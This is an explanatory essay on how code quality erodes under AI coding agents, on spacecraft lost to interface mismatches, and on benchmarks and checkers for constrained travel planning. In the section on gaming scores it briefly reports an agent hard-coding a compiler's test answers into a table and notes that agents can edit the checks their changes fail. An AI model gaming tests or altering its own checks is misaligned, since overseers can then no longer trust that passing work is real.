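The comparison of levels is more convincing than the comparison of growth rates. For the human projects, the researchers measured the code at up to 30 randomly sampled past changes per project, so one step can span many changes. For the agents, each step is a checkpoint that requires one new feature, and even late in a problem they changed lines equal to about 30% of the program. Five times as much erosion per step therefore doesn't mean five times as much for the same amount of work. A fairer comparison would have people write the same 36 programs.

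### Instructions to write better code

Orlanski and colleagues then gave three OpenAI models instructions that listed wasteful habits to avoid. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The code started out cleaner but generally got worse at about the same rate as before, though GPT 5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints. Asking for a written plan first also improved quality, but by less.

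The cleaner code did not pass more tests. GPT 5.5 passed 18 of the 196 checkpoints when given the list of bad habits and 29 without it, and the other two models did no better with the list. If erosion made a program much harder to extend, the cleaner programs should have had an advantage at later checkpoints. The instructions may have cancelled out this advantage by hurting performance in other ways, such as leaving the agent less attention for unusual cases. The result isn't decisive, but it is a reason to doubt that lower erosion means a better design.

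The definitions suggest the same. In the search tool, the most important design decision is whether to keep the languages separate. An agent could scatter the details of Python across forty short functions, and the code would still have an erosion of 0. Verbosity might rise when the agent copies those functions for each new language, but only after the mistake has been made. Erosion does detect a common kind of neglect, in which an agent adds code to whatever function is nearest. It is a much weaker measure of whether the agent divided the program in the right places.

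### Does agents' code make the next change harder?

Orlanski and colleagues distinguish SlopCodeBench from benchmarks such as SWE-CI, which take their tasks from the history of open-source projects. People have already designed most of the program in those projects, so agents never have to deal with the consequences of their own early decisions. But an agent may fail a late task in SlopCodeBench because the task is hard, because the code is badly designed, or because the agent broke something earlier.

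Pan, Zhang and colleagues separated these causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The task and the tests were the same, so a difference in success should come from the earlier code.

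Across 1,996 such pairs, agents did 5.6 percentage points worse when they built on their own code. In one example, an agent's first change split a file into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own, because it reused the faulty logic.

When Pan and colleagues also required all the tests for earlier changes to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. Two-thirds of the starting points that agents had created already failed some of those tests, and the agents, who could not see the tests, rarely fixed the faults. But when the agents' earlier code passed all its tests, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', a difference that could be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from faults that carry over, not from agents' code being harder to maintain.

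SlopCodeBench offers some support for this. GPT 5.5 met the new requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints but passed every test at only 14.8%, so in nearly half of those cases an earlier feature was broken.

However, three changes are too few for architecture to erode much. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' own version of a typical change was 17 lines long. Design matters most when a change touches many modules, and bad structure causes trouble only after a lot of code has built up. The study shows that poor design is not the main problem after one or two small changes, but not whether it becomes the main problem after two hundred. The study also measured success by whether the tests passed, while the earlier experiments on structure measured how long the work took.

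### Gaming the scores, and rules that protect decisions

Once a team uses a score as a target, programmers and agents can improve the score without improving the design. In the second version of Martin's Copy program, a programmer can bring every distance to 0 by moving the copying class into its own module, separate from the abstract Reader and Writer. The program works as before, and the move goes against Martin's advice to group classes that people can only reuse together.

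Erosion is just as easy to lower. In the program with one function of complexity 20, an agent could cut that function into three pieces that always run one after another. Each piece would have a complexity of about 7, and erosion would fall from 0.53 to 0, but someone following the logic would have to read three functions instead of one. Automated searches find such shortcuts if they raise the score, as the agent did when it put the answers to a compiler's tests in a table. Orlanski and colleagues' agents had no score to aim at, so this probably didn't affect their results, but a company that put erosion into its automatic checks would have to worry about it.

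Supporters of automated rules can reply that most rules are not meant to measure quality. Suppose a team plans to replace its database next year and therefore decides that only one module may use it. A test of that rule checks exactly what the team wants, which is to have the database calls in one place, whereas nobody wants a distance of 0.1 for its own sake. Automating the rule applies the team's earlier judgment to every change, even when changes arrive faster than anyone can review them.

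This is a good reply, and it explains why conformance checks seem more useful than scores even though they are simpler. But programmers and agents can still obey such a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, an agent barred from calling the tax module can copy the calculation instead. The diagram then shows no violations, but the shop has a fourth version of the tax rules. A separate test for duplicated code might catch this, if someone has added one.

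Rules also preserve bad decisions. The agents that wrote the C compiler had design documents for each major part, and a conformance check might have found that the code followed them. But it would not have detected the problem Lattner objected to, which was that the optimiser worked by reading assembly text. Strict rules can block good decisions too. In NetBSD, a rule based on the developer's first diagram would have rejected the file system's calls to the Pager, which were there for speed.

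Teams therefore need a way to make exceptions and to retire rules whose reasons no longer apply. This is harder with AI agents, because an agent whose change fails a check can often edit the check as easily as the code. A team that wants its rules to hold has to keep them where the agent can't change them and have a person review each request for an exception.

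## Three space missions lost to mismatches between components

An automated rule can protect an interface only if someone has written down what each side needs from the other. Spacecraft can be lost when nobody has done this, or when a programmer doesn't follow what was written. Engineers test the parts of a spacecraft thoroughly, and after a loss an official board usually publishes what went wrong. Boards examined three losses between 1996 and 1999, and none blamed broken equipment.

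### A number too large for Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the guidance units, which measured how the rocket was pointing and moving. The main computer used their data to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket had one active unit and one backup. Both ran the same software, almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

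Part of that software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this meant that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, which was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, apparently because they did not want to change software that worked.

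The alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted the number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after ignition the number exceeded that limit. The conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a turn that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

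The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults. If one unit fails by chance on one flight in 1,000, two independent units will both fail on only one flight in a million. But two copies of the same program with the same input make the same mistake, so the backup gave no protection against a design error.

Comparing the guidance unit with its specification would not have revealed the fault, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that document. Engineers had looked for every operation that could fail as the conversion did, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the three could not get too large, but for the horizontal bias this was true on Ariane 4 and not on Ariane 5.

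The supplier tested the inertial reference units under harsher conditions than it expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's trajectory. Simulations of complete flights used software models in place of the units. The project had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly on the grounds that they had already been qualified on their own. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed as it had in flight.

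### A false touchdown on Mars

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999, but nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had chosen not to send data during the descent, so no one can be sure what happened. A board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, had "little doubt" that the engines had shut down too early (*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, 2000).

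The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor. The software cut the engines if any sensor signalled contact on two consecutive readings, 10 milliseconds apart. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could set off a sensor for 5 to 33 milliseconds. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one under 10 milliseconds never does. A signal of *t* milliseconds between those lengths covers two readings with probability (*t* − 10)/10, so one of 16 milliseconds would count as a touchdown 60% of the time.

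The software held back the engine shutdown command until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. By then it had recorded the false touchdown, and it never erased the record. At 40 metres it also tested each sensor for faults, but the false signal had stopped about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. The software would then have cut the engines at once. The lander was falling at 13 metres per second, and under Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s² it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, called it "almost a certainty" that at least one leg had produced a false signal that the software accepted.

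Several reviews came close to finding the fault. The requirements for the whole lander called for the software to start reading the sensors early, to keep the processor's workload steady, but not to use the data until the lander was near the ground. The software's own requirements included the early readings but omitted the restriction on using the data. Neither document mentioned false signals. According to JPL, engineers had recorded a false signal when they tested the legs on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, another group went through the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.

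The project tested the legs and the software together on 4 June 1998. Technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing, so the software registered nothing. After they corrected the wiring, they pushed up on the footpads by hand and the sensors signalled a touchdown. They did not unfold the legs again, though doing so might have revealed the error.

Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed the ways the descent could fail, including an early touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software, and its description satisfied the team. The experts had identified the right risk, but they relied on a summary instead of examining the software, which contained the error. The error, which took one line of code to fix, came to light after the loss, when a test engineer working on the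 next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it and saw the engines stop anyway.

### Pounds and newtons

Ten weeks before the lander arrived, NASA had lost the lander's companion, the Mars Climate Orbiter. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how. The orbiter used spinning wheels to stay pointed the right way, and sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel gradually made them spin too fast. To slow them, it fired small thrusters, which also pushed it slightly off course. After each firing, a program on the ground calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out the orbiter's path.

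A written interface specification required the program to give the push in newton-seconds, but it used pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the file listed a push of 44.5 newton-seconds as 10. The navigation software therefore underestimated every push by about 78%.

These errors built up over a nine-month journey. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on the first approach. In the last week their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and they fell to 110 an hour before arrival. The orbiter needed a height of at least 80 kilometres to survive, but its actual height was about 57.

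A reviewer with the specification and the record of a single firing could have found the mistake. But according to NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tested the program from end to end. Without the specification, a reviewer could have read either program and seen nothing wrong, because calculating in pounds is not an error in itself.

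The navigators also had chances to notice the error. In April 1999 they saw that the file did not match the orbiter's motion, but they raised this by email instead of using the formal procedure for reporting problems. The pushes were hard to measure because they were mostly at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, and the navigators could directly measure only the orbiter's speed along that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, partly because nobody had told them that the project had dropped a daily flip that would have cancelled the effect of the sunlight. The orbiter's own software was calculating the pushes correctly and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

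### Which faults a local check could have found

The orbiter's fault was confined to one program, which did not follow its written specification. Someone who knew nothing about navigation could have shown this by comparing the specification with one line of the program's output.

Ariane's guidance units would have passed the same kind of check, because they behaved as specified, even when they shut down. Finding the fault required comparing the specification with the new rocket's trajectory, and the agreement to leave the trajectory out of the specification made that comparison less likely.

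The lander is harder to classify. Its software met its own requirements, but those omitted a sentence from the requirements for the whole lander, and a reviewer who carefully compared the two documents would have found the omission. Restoring the sentence might not have been enough, though, because it ruled out any "use" of the sensor data before the lander was near the ground, and a programmer could argue that recording a reading is not using it. A reviewer had to know that the unfolding legs set off the sensors to see why the recording was dangerous, and that information was in the mechanical engineers' test results.

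### Leveson's thesis

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its individual components. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to. A component can be unreliable but harmless if the rest of the system copes when it fails. It can also be reliable but dangerous, like the lander's touchdown software, which would have made the same mistake every time it got the same signals. Accidents can therefore happen without any component failing, and Leveson counts the loss of the lander among them.

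The Ariane 501 inquiry supports this view. Its board described the shutdown as the loss of "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Neither better hardware nor a third copy of the same unit would have saved the rocket.

Leveson's method starts from the whole system. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map which parts control which others. For each command, they ask how it could cause harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. For the lander, one harmful command is to shut down the engine in mid-air. Analysts then ask what could cause that command, and a false signal from a leg is one obvious answer.

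That is a good way to find the right question, but the lander's history shows that it is not enough. The experts who examined the descent before the landing also worked down from possible failures of the whole, and they considered a false touchdown, but they lacked a careful look at the code.

### The reply from assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists who prove programs correct have a way of working on one part at a time. Cliff Jones, Jayadev Misra, Mani Chandy and others developed it from the early 1980s, and it is known as assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part *M* comes with a promise of the form ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩, which means that if the part's surroundings satisfy the assumption *A*, the system containing *M* will satisfy the guarantee *G*. The simplest rule for two parts is:

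If ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*G*⟩

In words, *M*₁ ensures *G* as long as *A* holds, and *M*₂ ensures *A* whatever happens, so the two running together ensure *G*. If engineers write down every assumption and prove that every part provides what it guarantees, they don't have to examine the combination.

Writing down each component's assumptions can save a lot of work. A system with 40 components has 780 pairs that could clash. If engineers write ten assumptions for each component, they have 400 statements to check, and they know what to look for in each check.

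Each of the three losses involved an assumption that was false:

| Spacecraft | Assumption | Why it was false | State of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The horizontal bias fits in 16 bits | The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster | Engineers agreed on it, but it was missing from the unit's specification |
| Mars Polar Lander | Two contact readings in a row mean the lander is on the ground | Unfolding the legs could set off the sensors | Nobody wrote it down |
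| Mars Climate Orbiter | The file gives pushes in newton-seconds | The program wrote pound-force seconds | The interface specification stated it |

An attempt at a proof would probably have exposed Ariane's problem. To prove that the conversion never fails, an engineer has to show that the horizontal bias stays below 32,768, and nothing in the unit's specification limited it. The proof would have stalled until someone wrote down a limit, which the people who knew the trajectory could then have checked. The engineers who left the variable unprotected had informally assumed that it would stay in range, but their reasons did not appear in the code, and outside reviewers could not easily find them in so much documentation. The inquiry recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it gets from equipment and check each one against the equipment's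 limits, which is close to assume-guarantee reasoning.

For the orbiter, the assumption was already in writing, but there was no check that the program followed it. Some programming languages can check this automatically by attaching units to numbers.

The lander is the hardest case for the reply. Its software requirements specified a shutdown after two contact readings from a working sensor, and a proof that the code did this would have succeeded. To find the error, someone would have had to try to prove that the engines never stop before the lander is on the ground. That claim concerns the whole lander, and following the rule would not lead engineers to choose it. The proof would also have needed the assumption that two contact readings mean a touchdown. No proof about the software could settle whether that was true, but the leg tests had already shown it was false.

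Promises can also depend on each other. Suppose two programs each promise to send a message once the other has sent one. If both wait forever, they keep their promises, but neither sends anything. There are valid rules for such circular cases. They are simplest for promises that something bad will never happen, because then it is enough to show that neither part can be the first to break its promise.

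So the reply still requires someone who understands the whole system to choose the guarantees and notice what they depend on, and Leveson's method is useful for this. Local checks can then cover much of the rest, and they can be repeated each time a part changes.

### Testing the parts together

Integration testing means running parts together to see whether they work as a system. It can reveal an assumption that nobody thought to write down, which checking against a document cannot do. Ariane 5's flight control system went through four levels of tests, from single pieces of equipment to the whole system, and each level was meant to cover what the previous one could not.

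The three projects weakened these tests in ways that seemed reasonable at the time. The models that replaced Ariane's guidance units contained only what their programmers knew about the units. The lander's technicians pushed on the footpads after the rewiring, which tested the wires but not the effect of unfolding the legs. JPL's board found that the lander had about half the budget of an earlier Mars mission and that many key technical areas depended on one person. It recommended the rule "test as you fly, and fly as you test". Tom Gavin of JPL attributed the orbiter's loss to a failure "to look at it end-to-end".

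Joint tests can still miss faults when all the real parts are present. The lander had a second software error, which JPL found while investigating the first. If the lander's receiver broke during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to a backup after a set time without commands. But after landing, the software started counting only once a command arrived, and a lander with a broken receiver would never get one. In each of several tests that continued through the landing, the testers sent commands after the landing to set up the fault. Those commands started the count, so the error did not show up.

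Past success can mislead in the same way. Each Ariane 4 flight tested the guidance software realistically, but on a trajectory that kept the horizontal bias small.

### Changes by coding agents that pass alone and fail together

AI agents that work on the same program at the same time can cause similar mismatches. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that keeps prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a fast store of recent prices, and edits the existing update function so that it clears a price from the cache whenever that price changes. A second agent, which can't see this work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns the cached price of 100.

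This case is more like Ariane than the orbiter because neither agent broke a written rule. The first agent's cache created a new rule that every price update must clear the cache, and the second agent had no way of knowing about it.

To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two together, and counted only the tests that passed on each change alone but failed on the combination. At first they had tested each change only with the tests for its own task, so a change that broke the other task's test by itself looked as if it had conflicted with the other change.

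They then took 12 functions from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. While GPT-5.5 wrote code that used one of these functions, a script renamed the function, added a required input or changed the type of its result. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A short message telling the model about the finished change fixed 89 of the 108.

The result was very different for changes that Django's developers had really made. Xia and colleagues paired up changes that the project had accepted and had agents redo the two tasks in each pair separately. Combining the agents' changes caused a failure in only one of 834 runs. The researchers think this is because development and review had already made the original changes compatible. They had also excluded every pair that conflicted in the text of the code.

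The 97% comes from interfaces that the researchers broke on purpose, and the near-zero rate comes from changes that people had already reconciled. Neither figure therefore shows how often agents working in parallel interfere with each other in practice. Measuring that would require records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed it. The study also tested only pairs of changes, so it can't show how often three changes clash even when each pair works together.

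Giving agents the information in time seems to be much more effective than repairing the damage afterwards. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports results for agents with contradictory tasks. Among models with downloadable weights, the best parallel arrangement succeeded 28% of the time, even with another model reconciling the changes. When one agent handed its work to the next, they succeeded 60% of the time.

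*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes treating the problem as scheduling. Before any agent starts, a planner assigns separate parts of the program to agents that will run at the same time. It also orders the merges so that a change to an interface goes in before the code that relies on it. A checker then builds and tests the merged program, a step the lander's experts skipped, instead of relying on the agents' reports.

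The planner needs a declared scope for each task, and the paper leaves open how to work out scopes automatically. In the price example, the second agent's task would probably list only the new bulk-update function. The planner could then treat the two tasks as independent and run them at the same time, unless someone had foreseen that adding a cache would affect every function that changes a price.

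## Checking travel plans against constraints on the whole trip

A travel plan has interfaces too, but most of them are times and prices, which are much easier to write down than what a spacecraft's parts assume about each other. Suppose two friends in Edinburgh have £900 for three days in London and make these bookings:

| Day | Booking | Time | Cost for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Train to London | arrives 13:10 | £150 |
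| Friday | Museum, timed ticket | 14:30 | £50 |
| Friday and Saturday | Hotel | – | £320 |
| Saturday | Theatre matinee | 14:30 | £130 |
| Sunday | River cruise | 11:00 | £40 |
| Sunday | Train home | leaves 15:00 | £140 |
| All three | Meals | – | £150 |

Each booking is sensible, but together they cost £980. The friends also need 40 minutes to get from the station to the museum, where they must arrive 15 minutes before their slot. If the train is on time, they have 25 minutes to spare. If it is 45 minutes late, they reach the museum at 14:35 and can't use their tickets.

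### What a running total catches

A running total shows the overspending, but if the friends pay in the order of the table, it doesn't pass £900 until meals, after they have paid for everything else. A better check subtracts both what they have spent and the least they still have to spend from the £900. Before they buy the theatre tickets, they have spent £520 and still need £290 for meals and the train home. That leaves £90, so they can't afford the £130 tickets.

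*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a training environment for AI travel agents that keeps a running total of spending. After one flight booking, for example, the total shows $474 spent from a budget of $1,700 and $1,226 left. The paper lists only the initial, spent and remaining amounts, so nothing is set aside for later days. Other rules need a longer record, such as a list of restaurants already chosen so that the traveler doesn't eat at the same one twice.

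A finished timetable is almost as easy to check, because each event only has to fit with the one before it. Comparing the train's arrival time with the museum slot reveals that the train is too late. But the friends need to consider the whole schedule to repair the plan. Suppose the museum has free slots at 15:00 on Saturday and 14:30 on Sunday. The first clashes with the matinee and the second with the train home. They could move the theatre to Saturday evening, but evening seats cost £30 more, and the trip is already £80 over budget.

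### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether language models can make travel plans that meet constraints on the whole trip. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. For each request, an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in databases and writes a plan, and a program then applies up to 13 checks. Eight cover common sense, such as not repeating a restaurant, and five cover requirements such as the budget and the type of room. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check that applies.

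GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of the requests. According to The Decoder's *TravelPlanner exposes the weaknesses of GPT-4 in travel planning*, no other model in the first test completed any.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a hierarchy of agents passed 36.8% of the requests with five or more constraints, while a single agent that alternated between reasoning and looking things up passed 2.1%. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with only 30 billion parameters passed 35.7% of the 1,000 test requests, and 47.9% after training on 300 generated planning problems. Setups vary between papers, so these figures are only roughly comparable with GPT-4's. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) still uses TravelPlanner as its main test because it is the most widely recognised, but warns that many high-scoring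 systems are too specialised in travel.

*CRAFT* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind look up travel times in a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route.

### WorldTravel

TravelPlanner's requests have only three or four constraints on average, and a planner can often satisfy them one at a time. *WorldTravel* (2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance and others, tests what happens when the constraints depend on each other. It has 150 tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Each has between 10 and 23 constraints, and more than 15 on average. These include 6 to 13 hard constraints, which are all about time:

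- A visit must start in an available slot, such as a tour at 14:00.
- It must fall within opening hours.
- It must last long enough, for example at least three hours for a thorough museum visit with children.
- The traveller must have time to get there from the previous stop.

The friends' late train breaks the last of these constraints. If visit *i* ends at time *f*ᵢ, the journey to visit *j* takes *τ*ᵢⱼ and the traveller must arrive *δ*ⱼ early, then visit *j* can't start before *f*ᵢ + *τ*ᵢⱼ + *δ*ⱼ. The benchmark's remaining constraints, labelled soft, cover calculating prices correctly and picking the right hotel.

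The researchers tightened the tasks by removing tickets and blocking time slots, often until only one itinerary worked. People checked each task in three rounds, and one of them solved it without seeing the answer. Scoring is automatic, with a small program for each constraint.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, produced a feasible plan in 32.67% of tasks when it got the information as text, and in 19.33% when it read it from images of booking pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.33% and 14.00%. Five people with graduate-level education tried a sample of 30 tasks, and 77.86% of their plans were feasible.

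GPT-5.2 broke an average of 22% of the hard constraints in a task. Each task had nine or ten, so if it broke them independently, only about one plan in ten would satisfy them all. In fact, one in three did, so its mistakes must be concentrated in certain plans. This is expected when constraints are linked, since one badly chosen museum slot can disrupt lunch and the rest of the afternoon.

To find out whether the models were simply failing to collect the facts, the researchers took the 30 tasks with the most timed bookings and put every opening hour, slot, journey time and minimum visit in the prompt. GPT-5.2 got 36.67% right (11 of 30), the same as when it had to look everything up. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%, but the result is still fairly good evidence that gathering facts from text was not GPT-5.2's main problem. Telling the models to ignore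 prices and hotels raised its score on all the tasks only from 32.67% to 33.33%.

Oddly, GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the 30 tasks that were supposed to be the most tightly linked than on all 150. Perhaps fixed bookings also help by leaving fewer choices to get wrong.

### Is there a limit at ten constraints?

The researchers also reported that planning collapses beyond about ten hard constraints. The table compares the average for ten models with the result expected if every constraint had the same independent chance of failing, set to match the first row.

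| Hard constraints | Feasible plans | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | 36% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% | 27% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 20% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% | 14% |

The scores fall much faster than independent mistakes would explain, so longer lists of constraints do seem to be harder in themselves. But the evidence for a particular limit is weak. The researchers made several tasks from each core scenario by changing details such as the travellers' ages or budget, so the tasks with the most constraints may come from a few unusually hard scenarios. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, also handled more constraints than the others, staying above 40% up to nine constraints and scoring 13.5% at ten or eleven.

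### Later results

PlanningBench covers more than 30 kinds of planning, including staff rotas and emergency response, and puts all the necessary information in the prompt. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92% of the checklist items but got only 63% of plans entirely right. Zhao and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models make good local decisions but fail to fit them together. But a model that satisfied 92% of items independently would also get about 62% of six-item plans entirely right, so the gap alone doesn't prove this. The paper's error analysis is more informative. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's failures were wrong calculations or assignments, and 15% were omitted constraints.

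*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 800 travel requests, 533 of which could be met. The best model, GPT-5.6, produced a faultless plan for 46.2% of those 533, and the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 did much better on the timetable alone, with 86.3% of its schedules physically workable. This suggests that timing need not be the main obstacle for a strong model with the right tool, although GPT-5.6's tool calculated travel times with the same formula as the scoring program, and TREK's schedules are probably looser than WorldTravel's.

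Stronger models have come out since all of these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current model can do. But they suggest that the problem persisted through a few generations of models. *LifePlanner* (August 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models, and found them still far from reliable when a trip had many constraints.

### Letting a program find the broken rule

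Checking a plan is much easier than making one, so one remedy is to have a model write the plan and a program check it. If the friends' train is 45 minutes late, the program can report that their museum visit can't start before 14:50, too late for its 14:30 slot. This report is a witness, since anyone can confirm it from a few numbers. Unlike a novel without contradictions, a plan that works also has a short proof, because the program can check it against every rule on a fixed list.

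Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general version called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, critics check it, and the model revises it based on their feedback until they find no more problems. In *LLMs for Human Mobility*, a survey of research on AI and travel, Gao and Wu (2026) explain that the critics can be programs, other models or people. They report that critics substantially improved travel plans in one test, though the test's requests were simple and included little about what real travellers prefer.

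The model may still fail to find a repair, or may fix one violation by causing another. A second approach uses the model only to translate the request into formal constraints, then leaves the planning to a solver, a program that searches systematically for an answer. Six visits with ten possible start times each allow a million timetables, which a computer can check in seconds. Gao and Wu describe several such systems, including one that treats a trip as a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. The method depends on an accurate translation, and *CRAFT* notes that many of these solvers accept only a fixed set of constraint types.

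A solver can also establish that no plan exists, which repeated repairs can't do. TREK includes 267 impossible requests. Some name a hotel that doesn't exist, some need a direct flight that no airline runs, and some have a budget below the cost of the cheapest possible trip. A model gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason, which GPT-5.6 did 97% of the time.

A checker can also run while the plan is being built. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) turns each of TravelPlanner's constraints into a separate check that must pass before the plan advances. This prevents an agent from building on a mistake, but passing every check so far does not guarantee that the trip can be finished. For example, the friends' plan was within budget at every step until the meals were added.

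### Hard rules for a checker and soft ones for a judge

Researchers often express rules about the order of events in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". In one puzzle from *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to reach a red ball, which takes four moves. The task then adds three rules: the green door must always stay locked, the agent must visit room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 at that time or later. With these rules, the shortest solution takes 14 moves. OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 all gave invalid plans. R1's plan broke the rule about the box, which a program can detect by following the plan move by move, without judging whether the plan looks reasonable.

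*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool for people who don't write formal logic. The user types each requirement in ordinary English and marks it as hard or soft. For a family trip to Venice, a hard rule might be that the children wear life jackets in the water, and a soft one that the pace should be relaxed.

1. A language model translates each hard rule into temporal logic and then back into English, so that the user can confirm it.
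2. Another model writes three plans.
3. A model converts each plan into the language of a model checker, a program that tests whether a description of events obeys a set of logical rules.
4. The model checker lists the hard rules that each plan breaks.
5. An AI judge gives each plan one to five stars for the soft rules and explains the rating.
6. The user changes the rules or comments on a plan, and the model revises it using the list of broken rules.

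The weak point is the translation. Lee and colleagues compared the tool's versions of 36 hard rules with versions written by hand. The text was 83% similar on average, though this measures wording rather than correctness. In 13 rules, the model got the name of an event wrong. For example, it wrote "mom_external_battery_charger" where the correct name was "mom_takes_battery_charger". A person would see that these mean the same thing, but a model checker treats them as unrelated, so it could report a broken rule when the plan had obeyed it. In four other rules, the model dropped a logical connection. "Give the cook a snack while cooking" became "give a snack at some point", which a plan could satisfy by giving the snack after dinner.

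Twelve people tried the tool with different parts switched off. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than one without any constraints, and they needed fewer rounds to fix their plans with it. The full version also took fewer rounds than one with only soft rules and the AI judge, but its ratings were not significantly better, perhaps partly because each check took about three minutes. Six people were also frustrated when the checker misread a rule or missed a violation, because they expected hard rules to be certain.

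One participant complained that a plan got five stars even though it broke hard rules. The judge was rating only how well the plan followed the soft rules, so its rating may have been fair, but the screen made it look like a rating of the whole plan. A simple fix would be to withhold the stars until a plan passes the hard checks.

### Models that check their own plans

Asking a model to check its own plan is simpler, but a model that missed a closing time when it wrote the plan may well miss it again. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup unit gave no protection because it ran the same software as the main one.

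*EvoMem* (Fan, Yan and Mortazavi, 2025) compared several ways of using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to plan trips, meetings and calendars. Results were mixed when the model reviewed and revised its own answers. It did better when one copy first listed all the constraints and a second copy scored each plan against that list. If a plan got less than a perfect score, the planner received a list of the errors and tried again, up to five times. Keeping the constraints and earlier mistakes visible to the planner helped further. The full system raised the share of trips Gemini planned correctly from 34.75% to over 50%.

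All the copies were the same model, so the gain can't come from a more capable checker. It probably comes from the written list, which turns "is this a good plan?" into a series of narrow questions. But with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the system lowered the meeting score from 37.2% to 33.7%, though it raised the calendar score from 45.6% to 66.8%. A model that scores a plan against a list can also make arithmetic mistakes, so a program is the better checker for rules that are only about times and prices.

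### Valid trips that nobody would enjoy

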